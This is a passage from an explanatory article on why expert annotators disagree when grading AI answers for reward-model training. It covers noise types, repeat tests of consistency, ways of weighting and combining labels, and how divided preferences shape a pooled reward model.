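| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians disagreed (the chance of disagreement divided by the chance of agreement) were 2.55 times as high as when the question had no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This suggests that a project can prevent some disagreement by adding missing facts to the question, such as the patient's age or medicines. Most disagreement would remain, since the type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

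The criteria may also explain part of the effect. When judging whether an answer sought the context it needed, physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases, compared with 19.2% when judging whether it expressed uncertainty properly. Questions with missing information probably come with more criteria about seeking context, and a grader then has to decide whether one vague follow-up question is enough. By contrast, two physicians who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that an answer admits the evidence is unclear. The finding about genuine uncertainty therefore applies to grading answers against criteria, and may not hold when physicians choose between two treatments.

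### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Borgohain and Mariathas describe their results with terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about variation in professional judgement.

**Level noise** is a difference in overall strictness, as when one lawyer rates every letter two points lower than another.

**Pattern noise** is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. A lawyer of average strictness may be harsh on letters that threaten the landlord and generous to letters that offer a compromise.

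**Occasion noise** is variation within one person's judgements, as when a lawyer passes a letter on Monday but would fail it on Friday.

Pattern noise may reflect a professional outlook that someone has held for 20 years, so the word "noise" is misleading. Level and pattern noise can both be systematic disagreement, but they affect training differently. Level noise disappears in pairwise comparisons, because a lawyer who takes two points off every letter still picks the same winner. The lawyer who dislikes threats picks different winners from colleagues, and the reward model learns from those choices.

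### Why the two studies seem to conflict

In the psychiatrist study, one person's strictness dominated a factor, while in HealthBench a physician's general leniency explained almost nothing. This is partly because the psychiatrists used a five-point scale, on which a strict rater can take a point off every answer. HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria, so strictness matters only for borderline answers. If the criterion is naming the right drug, even a strict physician will pass an answer that plainly does so.

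The number of raters also matters. Without C, the other two psychiatrists' averages on boundaries would differ by only 0.28 points. A grader like C would barely affect the overall figures among 186 graders but can dominate them among three. Jafari and colleagues report narrow margins of error for their ICCs, but those margins don't account for how much the results might change with three other psychiatrists. The study is good evidence that a small panel of qualified people can disagree this badly, but weak evidence of how often that happens.

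Most importantly, the 2.4% figure covers only level noise. Two lawyers could each pass half of the letters they read, with one passing all the cautious letters and failing the combative ones, and the other doing the reverse. They would be equally lenient, so there would be no level noise, but they would disagree about every letter. Differences in outlook like those the psychiatrists described could be just as common among the HealthBench physicians without changing the 2.4% figure.

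When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to have a different standard for each criterion, the share of variation they had attributed to the criterion fell by half. This suggests that about 8% of all the variation came from physicians who were strict or lenient on particular criteria, more than three times as much as from general leniency. C was the same sort of grader, far stricter than A on boundaries but only half a point stricter on correctness. A project could easily miss such a grader if it compares only overall averages, so it should compare its experts on each criterion or factor separately.

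Even then, most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained. It could be occasion noise, or pattern noise that depends on finer details of the answers. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each answer once, and no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so neither study can show whether a rating reflects a stable professional view or a judgement that might have changed a week later.

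## Testing whether one person's judgement is stable

In a repeat test, a person judges the same item a second time without seeing their first answer, and the project records whether the two answers match. Without this test, the project can't tell how much of the disagreement between people comes from individuals judging inconsistently.

In each of the three panels of lawyers who compared the two answers to the tenant, 75 of the 100 chose answer A, so two lawyers picked at random agree about 62% of the time. If every lawyer compares the answers again a month later, the share who repeat their choice differs between panels. On the panel of 75 cautious and 25 combative lawyers, everyone does. On the mixed panel, the 50 housing lawyers repeat their choice, but the company lawyers are guessing and half of them do, which makes 75% overall. On the last panel, each lawyer chooses B one time in four.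 A lawyer there picks A twice with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and B twice with probability 0.25 × 0.25, so 62.5% repeat their choice, about the same as the rate at which two different lawyers agree.

If people judge afresh each time, then

disagreement with others − disagreement with oneself

is the part of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. It is 38 percentage points on the first panel, 13 on the second and roughly zero on the third.

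*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people disagreed with each other and with their own earlier labels. Sixteen online workers labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart, for four language tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive. They disagreed with each other on 33.3% of the labels and with themselves on 25.8%. Only the 7.5-point gap, less than a quarter of the disagreement between workers, came from lasting differences. A manager who saw only the 33.3% might have mistaken all of it for diversity of opinion.

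Explaining why someone's judgement wavers is harder. Abercrombie and colleagues propose that people who disagree with each other but are each consistent hold different perspectives, and that if they also contradict themselves, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or they are careless. To check this, two researchers labelled each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict the agreement figures. But the researchers barely agreed with each other on some tasks (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), so the check may have failed because the labels were poor.

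### Running the test

The repeated items should be a random sample of each expert's work that covers every main type of question. Repeating only the items that experts disagreed on would make each expert look less stable than they are across all their work. The figures from Abercrombie and colleagues probably have this bias, because they chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Someone who judges 2,000 items can easily do this, but a lawyer who judges 100 would have to repeat 15 to 20% of the work to reach the minimum. Even 20 repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. A lawyer who is consistent 75% of the time will typically give the same answer on 11 to 18 of them, and someone who guesses between two answers will typically do so on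 6 to 14. A small project should therefore pool repeats across people to estimate consistency for a type of question, and be slow to dismiss anyone over a single low score.

The wait before a repeat test should be long enough that people judge the item again instead of remembering their first answer. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported repeat tests. Fifteen of these gave too little detail to work out the wait, and most of the others repeated the items in the same session. Two papers compared different waits, and both found that people became less consistent as the wait grew. A consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the wait. One to two weeks is reasonable for most projects, though a lawyer may remember a striking memo for longer.

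When experts compare two answers, half of the repeats should swap the order of the answers and half should keep it. A lawyer who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict every earlier choice if it is swapped. Without the repeats in the original order, the project can't separate the effect of position from the effect of time. The wording of the question and the answers should stay the same. A few items with an obvious answer also help, since someone who gets those wrong probably isn't paying attention.

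### Preferences, similarity and labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examined whether people like a chatbot to use what it knows about them. Participants compared two model-written answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days to judge some of the same pairs again, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better.

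The sample is too small to show that slight preferences are less stable than strong ones, though it makes sense that they would be. The true rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from 41% to 75%, and chance could explain the whole gap between slight and strong ones. Some of the mismatches may also have been ties, since the scale included "about the same". The researchers nevertheless built their reward model on the strong preferences alone, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which someone had expressed a preference.

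People's ratings looked much more stable in Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated how similar two answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, first overall and then for meaning and form. Each person saw three pairs again in reversed order, which made 24 repeats for each type of rating. They gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Different people agreed less well with each other. Their ratings of meaning were more than a point apart in 18.5% of comparisons, and agreement (alpha) was only 0.329.

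These people seem to have stable but different ideas of what "similar" means. However, they may have remembered their answers, because the repeats came in the same sitting, sometimes only 12 items after the original, and both rounds of rating took about an hour in total. Rating similarity is also more forgiving than choosing between two answers. A slight change of mind moves a rating from 3 to 4, which counts as a near miss, but it reverses a choice between two equally good answers. Reversing the order was a weak test too, because how similar A is to B is the same question as how similar B is to A. The result therefore does not show that people would keep the same preferences if the order of the answers were reversed.

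In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reread three Sumerian myths, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Each time, the expert divided the text into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". The expert placed the boundaries fairly consistently (kappas of 0.47 to 0.73 for the three myths) but was much less consistent in labelling the segments (0.17 to 0.29).

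The long wait can't explain why the labels were less stable than the boundaries, because the expert made both in the same readings. Nor can unfamiliarity, because the expert had invented the seven functions. But the functions had names and no definitions, so the expert had a great deal to decide afresh each time. In two of the myths, the expert often used the same function again but started it one step earlier or later, so the changes were not random. One reader can't show what experts in general do, but a lawyer could plausibly mark the same paragraph of a memo as weak every time, yet call it "incomplete" in March and "unclear" in June. A project that records where the expert sees a problem separately from what the expert calls it can find out which judgement to rely on.

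### When a change of mind is learning

A second judgement may differ from the first because the annotator has got better at the job. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues had 25 people label the persuasion techniques in written dialogues, choosing from a list of 20. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Everyone labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

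The experts' average alpha with their own earlier labels was 0.514, compared with 0.394 for the others. The total number of labels across everyone hardly changed, but people kept only about 65% of their original labels. They were most consistent about techniques with visible signs, such as flattery. They were least consistent about "liking", which they kept only 41% of the time and often replaced with a more specific technique. This could well be learning, since a person who starts with a vague category may later notice a better one.

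Markiewicz and colleagues also gave a language model 30 examples with either the early or the late labels, and had it label the other dialogues. With the late labels, its answers overlapped slightly more with the annotators' (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers take this as a sign of better data. But the annotators had attended a session to clear up misunderstandings just after the first 30 dialogues. The late labels and the labels used for the test both came after that session, so they may match better for that reason alone.

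A third round would help separate learning from occasion noise. If the experts are learning, their second and third judgements should agree more than their first and second, and the changes should mostly run in one direction. An easier precaution is to let experts practise before the first judgement that counts.

### Whether there is a preference to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues base their doubts about whether annotators have preferences at all on sixty years of research into how people answer questions.

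In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions months or years later. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have picked an answer to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Later survey research found that offering a "don't know" option changes the results greatly.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated with gambles in 1971. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but then put a higher price on the unlikely one, because choosing drew their attention to the odds and pricing drew it to the money. Similarly, a lawyer comparing two pieces of advice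 for a tenant may prefer the cautious one just after dealing with an eviction and the combative one after a week of stubborn landlords.

From this research Ghafouri and colleagues derive four categories of response, which they illustrate with data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated the answers with a slider, which the system recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Sometimes, though the study hadn't planned it, a person entered the same prompt again and got the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 such cases into their four categories.

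| Category | Where the answer comes from | Cases | Example from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real opinion but has to answer | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the item or misuses the scale | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
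| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not yet a settled one | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases can't show how common any of this is, because the team selected only pairs of scores at least 15 points apart. The wider set from which the cases came is a better guide to frequency. In that set, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points.

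The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classed a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about it, so they were almost certain to class all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and thanks that way. The inconsistencies may have other causes. Kirk and colleagues showed people up to four answers at once, and someone may score a plain greeting 100 beside three worse ones and 50 beside three better ones. They also acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores.

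### The 18.6% figure

In *PluriHarms*, the other dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). No prompt was repeated exactly, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that made the same request in different words. In one pair, both prompts asked how to manipulate a nuclear reactor while bypassing its safety systems, and one person rated one 100 and the other 0.

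Such large differences were more common on some subjects than others. About 24% of people gave the two reactor prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but only 5% did so for two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large differences as constructed preferences. But many of the people who scored the reactor prompts so differently may have been unable to judge a technical request about boron levels, which is a reason to hire raters with the relevant expertise.

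The researchers claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. No annotator scored the same prompt twice, so they measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as harm to children, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers treat as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

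But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who gives a low score to an innocent question about children and a high score to a sinister one will have a high ratio, even if they would give exactly the same scores next month. Someone who reacts to the theme and rates everything about children as harmful will have a low ratio. This may also be why the half of the annotators with lower ratios gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take that difference as evidence that inconsistent people are too permissive.

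The count of flipped prompts is also doubtful. It comes from repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote. According to the paper's appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure seems to add the two, giving 28 verdicts (18.7%), but only the 17 flipped when the less consistent half was removed. Most of the prompts were borderline by design, so removing a random half would probably have flipped some too.

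The reanalysis shows that the same person can give very different scores to the same or nearly the same thing, but it is poor evidence of how much this distorts a dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting people by consistency would produce a better reward model.

### Weak preferences

One objection is that a preference doesn't have to be stable to be useful. A model can learn a lawyer's weak preference for one option over another from many choices, and developers can estimate a separate noise level for each annotator.

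The arithmetic of repeat tests supports this. Suppose someone has the same lean on every pair and gives the same answer a share s of the time. Then they choose their favourite with probability

(1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

If ties are ignored, the 68.0% agreement in the memory study corresponds to a person choosing the option they usually prefer 80% of the time. The 58.6% agreement for slight preferences corresponds to 71%. A repeat test makes a weak preference look less consistent than it is, because either of the two answers can differ from the person's usual choice. Discarding every unstable judgement would therefore waste information.

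Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some weak preferences are worth training on, but reply that a noise model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all, or from a choice that follows the wording or the order of the answers. Collecting more data doesn't cancel out an effect of wording or order.

The second case is easier to detect, because a project can swap the order on half of the repeats and pool the results to see whether order affects the choices. The first is much harder. A lawyer who picks one side 75% of the time repeats a choice 62.5% of the time, and one who guesses repeats it 50% of the time. By Lee's rule for telling a preference from a coin toss, separating the two takes about 168 repeats, far more than any project will ask of one person. It takes less effort to offer "I can't judge this" as an option from the start and look closely at the questions on which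 experts often choose it.

### Consistent answers to a different question

High consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement either. An annotator who always prefers the longer memo will pass any repeat test, including one that swaps the order of the memos. An annotator who always uses "helpful" in a different sense from the one the project intended will also pass. The psychiatrist who gave almost every answer a 2 for boundaries would probably have done the same a month later. That would have confirmed that the ratings weren't careless, but not whether they came from a different view of good care or a different reading of an ambiguous scale.

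To learn how people understood a question, a project has to ask them. For the most thorough checks, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. They also suggest testing whether particular items work differently for different groups. For example, housing lawyers and company lawyers might disagree on one criterion but agree on the rest of the rubric. If the two groups read that criterion differently, the project should reword it and collect those judgements again before treating the disagreement as a difference of professional opinion.

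## Sorting out disagreements and combining labels

Agreement figures and repeat tests describe a whole set of judgements, but someone still has to decide what to do with an answer that one lawyer passed and another failed. Most projects take a majority vote, but whether that makes sense depends on why the lawyers disagreed.

### Finding the cause

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They warn that problems that look alike in the data need different remedies. In research they cite, managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Disagreement on that scale more often comes from problems with the instructions or the data, which firing annotators doesn't fix.

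For a disputed expert judgement, a project can check five possible causes, roughly in order of cost.

| Possible cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The expert withdraws the judgement on seeing it again | Correct it |
| Missing information | The experts assumed different facts | Add the facts and collect the judgements again |
| An unclear instruction | The experts see the same things in the answer but understand a criterion differently | Rewrite the criterion and collect the judgements again |
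| Unequal competence | One expert does worse on related questions with a known answer | Give that expert less weight, or send the question to specialists |
| Outlook or taste | The experts have the same facts, read the instruction in the same way and stand by their judgements | Keep both judgements |

The person who made a slip is best placed to identify it. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and explained each label. In a second round they judged their own labels and explanations. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had chosen it stood by their explanation. Unlike a repeat test, this review shows people their earlier answer, so some may defend a slip out of pride. Experts should review their labels before they hear what their colleagues decided. Otherwise a junior lawyer, for example, may withdraw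 a sound judgement because a partner disagreed.

A project can find missing information by asking each expert what fact would change their mind. One lawyer may have assumed that the tenant with the broken boiler has a year left on the lease, and another that the landlord can end the tenancy next month. Missing information was also the most useful clue to disagreement that Borgohain and Mariathas found in HealthBench. But real users leave out important facts too, so a project should keep some vague questions and have the experts judge whether the answer includes a request for the missing facts.

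An unclear instruction can make a capable annotator look incompetent. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues had online workers sort pictures of invented creatures into two classes, and told some of them to sort by colour. The wording was ambiguous, and a few workers gave nearly every creature the opposite label even though they could see the colours clearly.

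Differences in competence are easy to mistake for differences in outlook. Welinder and colleagues also showed people 240 pictures and asked whether each contained a duck. One group picked out only ducks, another also accepted grebes, and a third accepted grebes and geese. The researchers call these groups "schools of thought", although accepting a grebe as a duck is a mistake. Stable camps therefore don't prove that a question has more than one defensible answer. It helps to ask whether a fact would end the dispute. Telling people what a grebe is would probably have ended this one, whereas telling a combative housing lawyer about the risk of eviction probably wouldn't change the lawyer's view, because the lawyer already knows about it.

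Taste seems to cause much of the disagreement about ordinary chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two public datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. The annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted samples of the disputed pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Answer length contributed to the disagreement on 38% of the pairs in the first sample and 44% in the second. Underspecified prompts contributed on 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers on 14% and 24%.

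The researchers inferred these causes from the prompts and answers, so the annotators might have given different reasons. The prompts were also everyday questions, such as whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Disputes about legal advice are probably less about taste and more about the law.

Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for subjective questions as well as ambiguous ones. Such instructions work for many matters of taste, since a project can decide that memos should fit on two pages. An instruction to prefer cautious advice would also make lawyers agree, but only because the project had taken a side in their disagreement.

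Few projects can investigate every disputed item. A random sample of about 50 will show which causes of disagreement are common, and the project can then change the questions, the rubric or the panel before collecting more judgements. Disagreement on some items will have more than one cause. For example, *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

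### Majority vote and discussion

Suppose three doctors independently check whether a dose is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With more doctors, the majority would be right even more often. Jury theorems, which describe majorities of this kind, assume that one of the two options is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption.

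Now suppose that lawyers are split 60/40 over whether the tenant should pay the rent or withhold it, and a project asks three of them at random. By the same arithmetic, the majority gives the larger camp's view 64.8% of the time. With 201 lawyers, it does so about 99.8% of the time. The larger panel almost always shows which camp is larger, but it provides no evidence about which camp is right. The votes on this question would look the same if there were a correct answer and each lawyer had a 60% chance of finding it.

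Even when there is a correct answer, adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, which they seldom are. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of many expert panels rely on the same body of evidence. If the tenant's message leaves out that the lease has already ended, a hundred lawyers may all make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable, but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

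Some projects have the experts discuss a disputed item until they agree, or ask another expert to adjudicate. This works well when one person has spotted something the others missed, such as a clause deep in a long contract. Both methods assume that there is a right answer and that the discussion or the adjudicator will find it. *VariErr NLI* points out that conventional adjudication counts any label that someone gives up during the discussion as an error. But when two lawyers disagree because they differ in outlook, the one who gives way may just be more junior or more tired.

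A law firm may reasonably want a model that shares its senior partner's outlook, and can appoint that partner as adjudicator. It should then describe the labels as the partner's view, not as the correct answers. Whoever adjudicates, the project should save the judgements people made before the discussion. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were genuinely ambiguous, but still needed a single label for the next stage of their work.

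### Giving better judges more weight

A plain majority vote treats a specialist and a near-guesser alike. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that a weighted vote is best when judges choose independently between two options that are equally likely to be right. If a judge is right with probability p, the ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds:

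weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and five such judges together get 2.03. When all five disagree with the strong judge, the strong judge therefore outvotes them, but has only a 54% chance of being right. A sixth weak judge who agreed with the five would reverse the verdict.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two strong judges, who are each right 90% of the time, and three weak ones, who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one strong judge. With the ideal weights, the strong judges decide whenever they agree and the weak ones only break ties, and the group is right 92.7% of the time.

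In practice, nobody knows how often each judge is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate this without knowing the true answers. The Dawid–Skene method works in four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating those guesses as the truth, estimate how often each annotator gives each label to each type of item.
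3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose three lawyers check answers for legal errors, and half of the answers contain one. At some stage, the method estimates that the first lawyer flags 90% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones. The other two each flag 60% of the faulty answers and 40% of the sound ones. The first lawyer flags an answer that the other two pass.

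The flag multiplies the odds of an error by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each pass multiplies them by 2/3 (0.4/0.6). The resulting odds are 4 to 1, so the answer has an 80% chance of containing an error, even though the majority passed it. When the method next estimates the error rates, it counts this answer as 0.8 of a faulty answer that the first lawyer caught and the others missed.

The method estimates separate error rates for each type of item, which is useful because people make different kinds of mistake. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies it to five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays. Four of them were very accurate on healthy teeth but often missed decay. The fifth was much better at recognising decay than healthy teeth, and in 789 teeth only the fifth reported decay. A verdict of "healthy" from the fifth dentist is therefore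 stronger evidence that a tooth is healthy than the same verdict from any of the others.

The estimates can be poor when there is little data. A yes-or-no question requires two error rates per annotator, but a five-point scale requires 20. Pullin and colleagues warn that the standard calculation often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1, and they recommend a version that tracks the uncertainty. *AGORA* (2026) adds that the method does not fit qualities that vary continuously, because it sorts items into fixed classes.

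Dawid–Skene also assumes that every item has one true label. This is reasonable for a tooth, which a dentist can examine directly, but there may be no true label for two pieces of advice to a tenant.

### How a minority school comes to look incompetent

Suppose 60 cautious lawyers and 40 combative ones, all competent and consistent, compare many pairs of answers. The two groups agree on half the pairs and disagree on the rest.

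A majority vote makes the cautious choice the "true" label for every disputed pair. The cautious lawyers are then counted as right 100% of the time and the combative ones 50% of the time. That is no better than a coin toss, so the combative lawyers get a weight of zero and the next round produces the same labels. If the schools disagreed on 60% of the pairs, the combative lawyers would be counted as right 40% of the time. Their weight would be negative, and a combative vote for answer B would count as evidence for answer A. Reversing someone's votes is sensible if they misread an instruction about colours, but not if they hold a minority view of how to deal with landlords.

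The same circularity appears in cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) explains that the method measures people's competence by how closely they agree with the consensus, then calculates the consensus by giving competent people more weight. This is a reasonable way to learn what a group believes, but a poor test of whether a dissenting lawyer is wrong.

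Some methods allow for more than one school of thought. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the theory with several consensus answers. Welinder and colleagues' method lets annotators attend to different features of an image. It labelled 75.4% of the duck pictures correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD, which estimates one level of ability for each person and one level of difficulty for each picture. Estimating competence can therefore be worse than ignoring it if the method makes wrong assumptions about how people differ. But finding two groups of annotators doesn't show whether they belong to different schools of thought or have different levels of knowledge.

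A project can avoid this circularity by testing competence on questions with known answers. It could mix in answers that misstate a notice period or cite a repealed statute, and base each lawyer's weight on how many of these the lawyer catches. A combative lawyer who knows the law would then keep full weight on the disputed pairs. This assumes that people who know the rules also give better advice, which is plausible but not certain.

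### Separating competence from preference

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate competence from preference when clinicians override an AI system's recommendations. In its main example, the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for a patient with heart failure. This drug reduces the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%.

An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium level and accepts the recommendation to start the drug. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started anyone on the drug, and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, also inexperienced, accepts it, as they do 95% of recommendations. The vote is two to one for the drug, but only the experienced doctor's choice is good evidence about the treatment.

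Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each with a different lesson for the system.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The patient has admitted to not taking their medicine | Its record of the patient |
| Clinical judgement | The patient's potassium is too high | Its estimate of the best treatment |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
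| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Its record of the clinic's rules |
| Capability | The clinician has never started the drug | Its estimate of what this clinician can do |

If 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they lack confidence, an ordinary reward model would learn that the drug is a bad choice and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they would alternate between training a reward model and training a model of each clinician's capability, and give more weight to capable clinicians. The other 15 clinicians would prevail only if each of their choices counted more than 2.3 times as much as each override.

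The proposal is still partly circular. It estimates clinicians' capability from how well the reward model predicts their choices, so a skilled clinician with unusual views could still look incapable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the two models could settle on a shared bias. They would therefore test the reward model against patient outcomes, and reject it if the treatments it scores highly are associated with worse outcomes. This test needs careful statistics because sicker patients may receive different treatments. Singh and colleagues also warn of "amplification bias", in which the most capable clinicians share a bad habit and the weighting strengthens it.

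Singh and colleagues have not yet reported any results, and their outcome check would be hard to copy in law, where a project rarely learns how the advice turned out. Their system has to infer why a clinician overrode it, but an annotation project can ask its experts. Separate boxes for "I disagree with this advice" and "I don't know this area well enough" would collect much of the same information with little extra work.

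### Keeping the disagreement

If the experts still disagree after these checks, a project can record a soft label, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. A soft label doesn't require one true answer, but it does assume that the panel's split is worth reproducing, so it matters who was on the panel and whether each vote deserves equal weight. Soft labels are a poor substitute for the earlier checks because they don't record why the experts disagreed.

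Small panels also produce crude soft labels. With three judges, the recorded share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If the profession is split 60/40, three judges will all agree 28% of the time, making the pair look undisputed. The recorded share is typically off by about 28 percentage points with three judges and about 5 with 100.

Soft labels can be useful even when there is a right answer. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes research in which a model learned to predict soft labels alongside its main task. The model's performance improved even at identifying parts of speech, where there is less room for opinion.

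Whatever label a project uses for training, it should keep the individual judgements, because it can calculate any of these labels from them later but can't recover the judgements from a label.

### Answers that several experts would accept

A forced choice can also make a disagreement look more serious than it is. Out of 100 lawyers, 60 may prefer answer A and 40 answer B, although nearly all would be happy to send either to the tenant.

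Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested how often people accept more than one answer. They wrote prompts on subjects such as religion, work and language, using topics from Malaysian websites. Three language models each answered every prompt. Twenty Malaysians from several ethnic groups took part, with three judging the answers to each of the 107 prompts in the final data. Each judge marked each of the three answers as acceptable or not, gave a short reason, and could accept all of them or none.

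Judges accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three judges. Keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded the others. In one case, all three judges accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

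The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each person had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would still have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. Requiring unanimous approval lowers the observed figure to 21.5%, compared with about 18% under random acceptance. The study therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it gives little evidence that they agreed on which ones.

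Chua and colleagues chose topics on which Malaysians might reasonably differ and intended the answers to take different positions. The rate could be much lower for drug doses. One acceptable answer may also be clearly worse than another, so a developer who wants the best answer still needs to have the answers compared.

A project can collect both kinds of judgement by asking lawyers whether each answer is fit to send to the client, and then which is better. Suppose the lawyers split 60/40 between answers A and B. If most of those who prefer A would also send B, the developer has little reason to train the model to avoid B. If they would refuse to send B because it could get the tenant evicted, the split reflects a serious professional dispute.

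## Training one reward model on divided preferences

Most developers train a pooled reward model, which learns from all the annotators' judgements together and has no record of who made them. If the annotators want different things, the model's scores are a compromise between their preferences. The training method determines how those preferences are combined, often without anyone having decided how they should be.

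### The lost strength of preferences

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then puts A's score above B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average value is 0.6 for A and 2.0 for B. The scores are in the wrong order because each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much.

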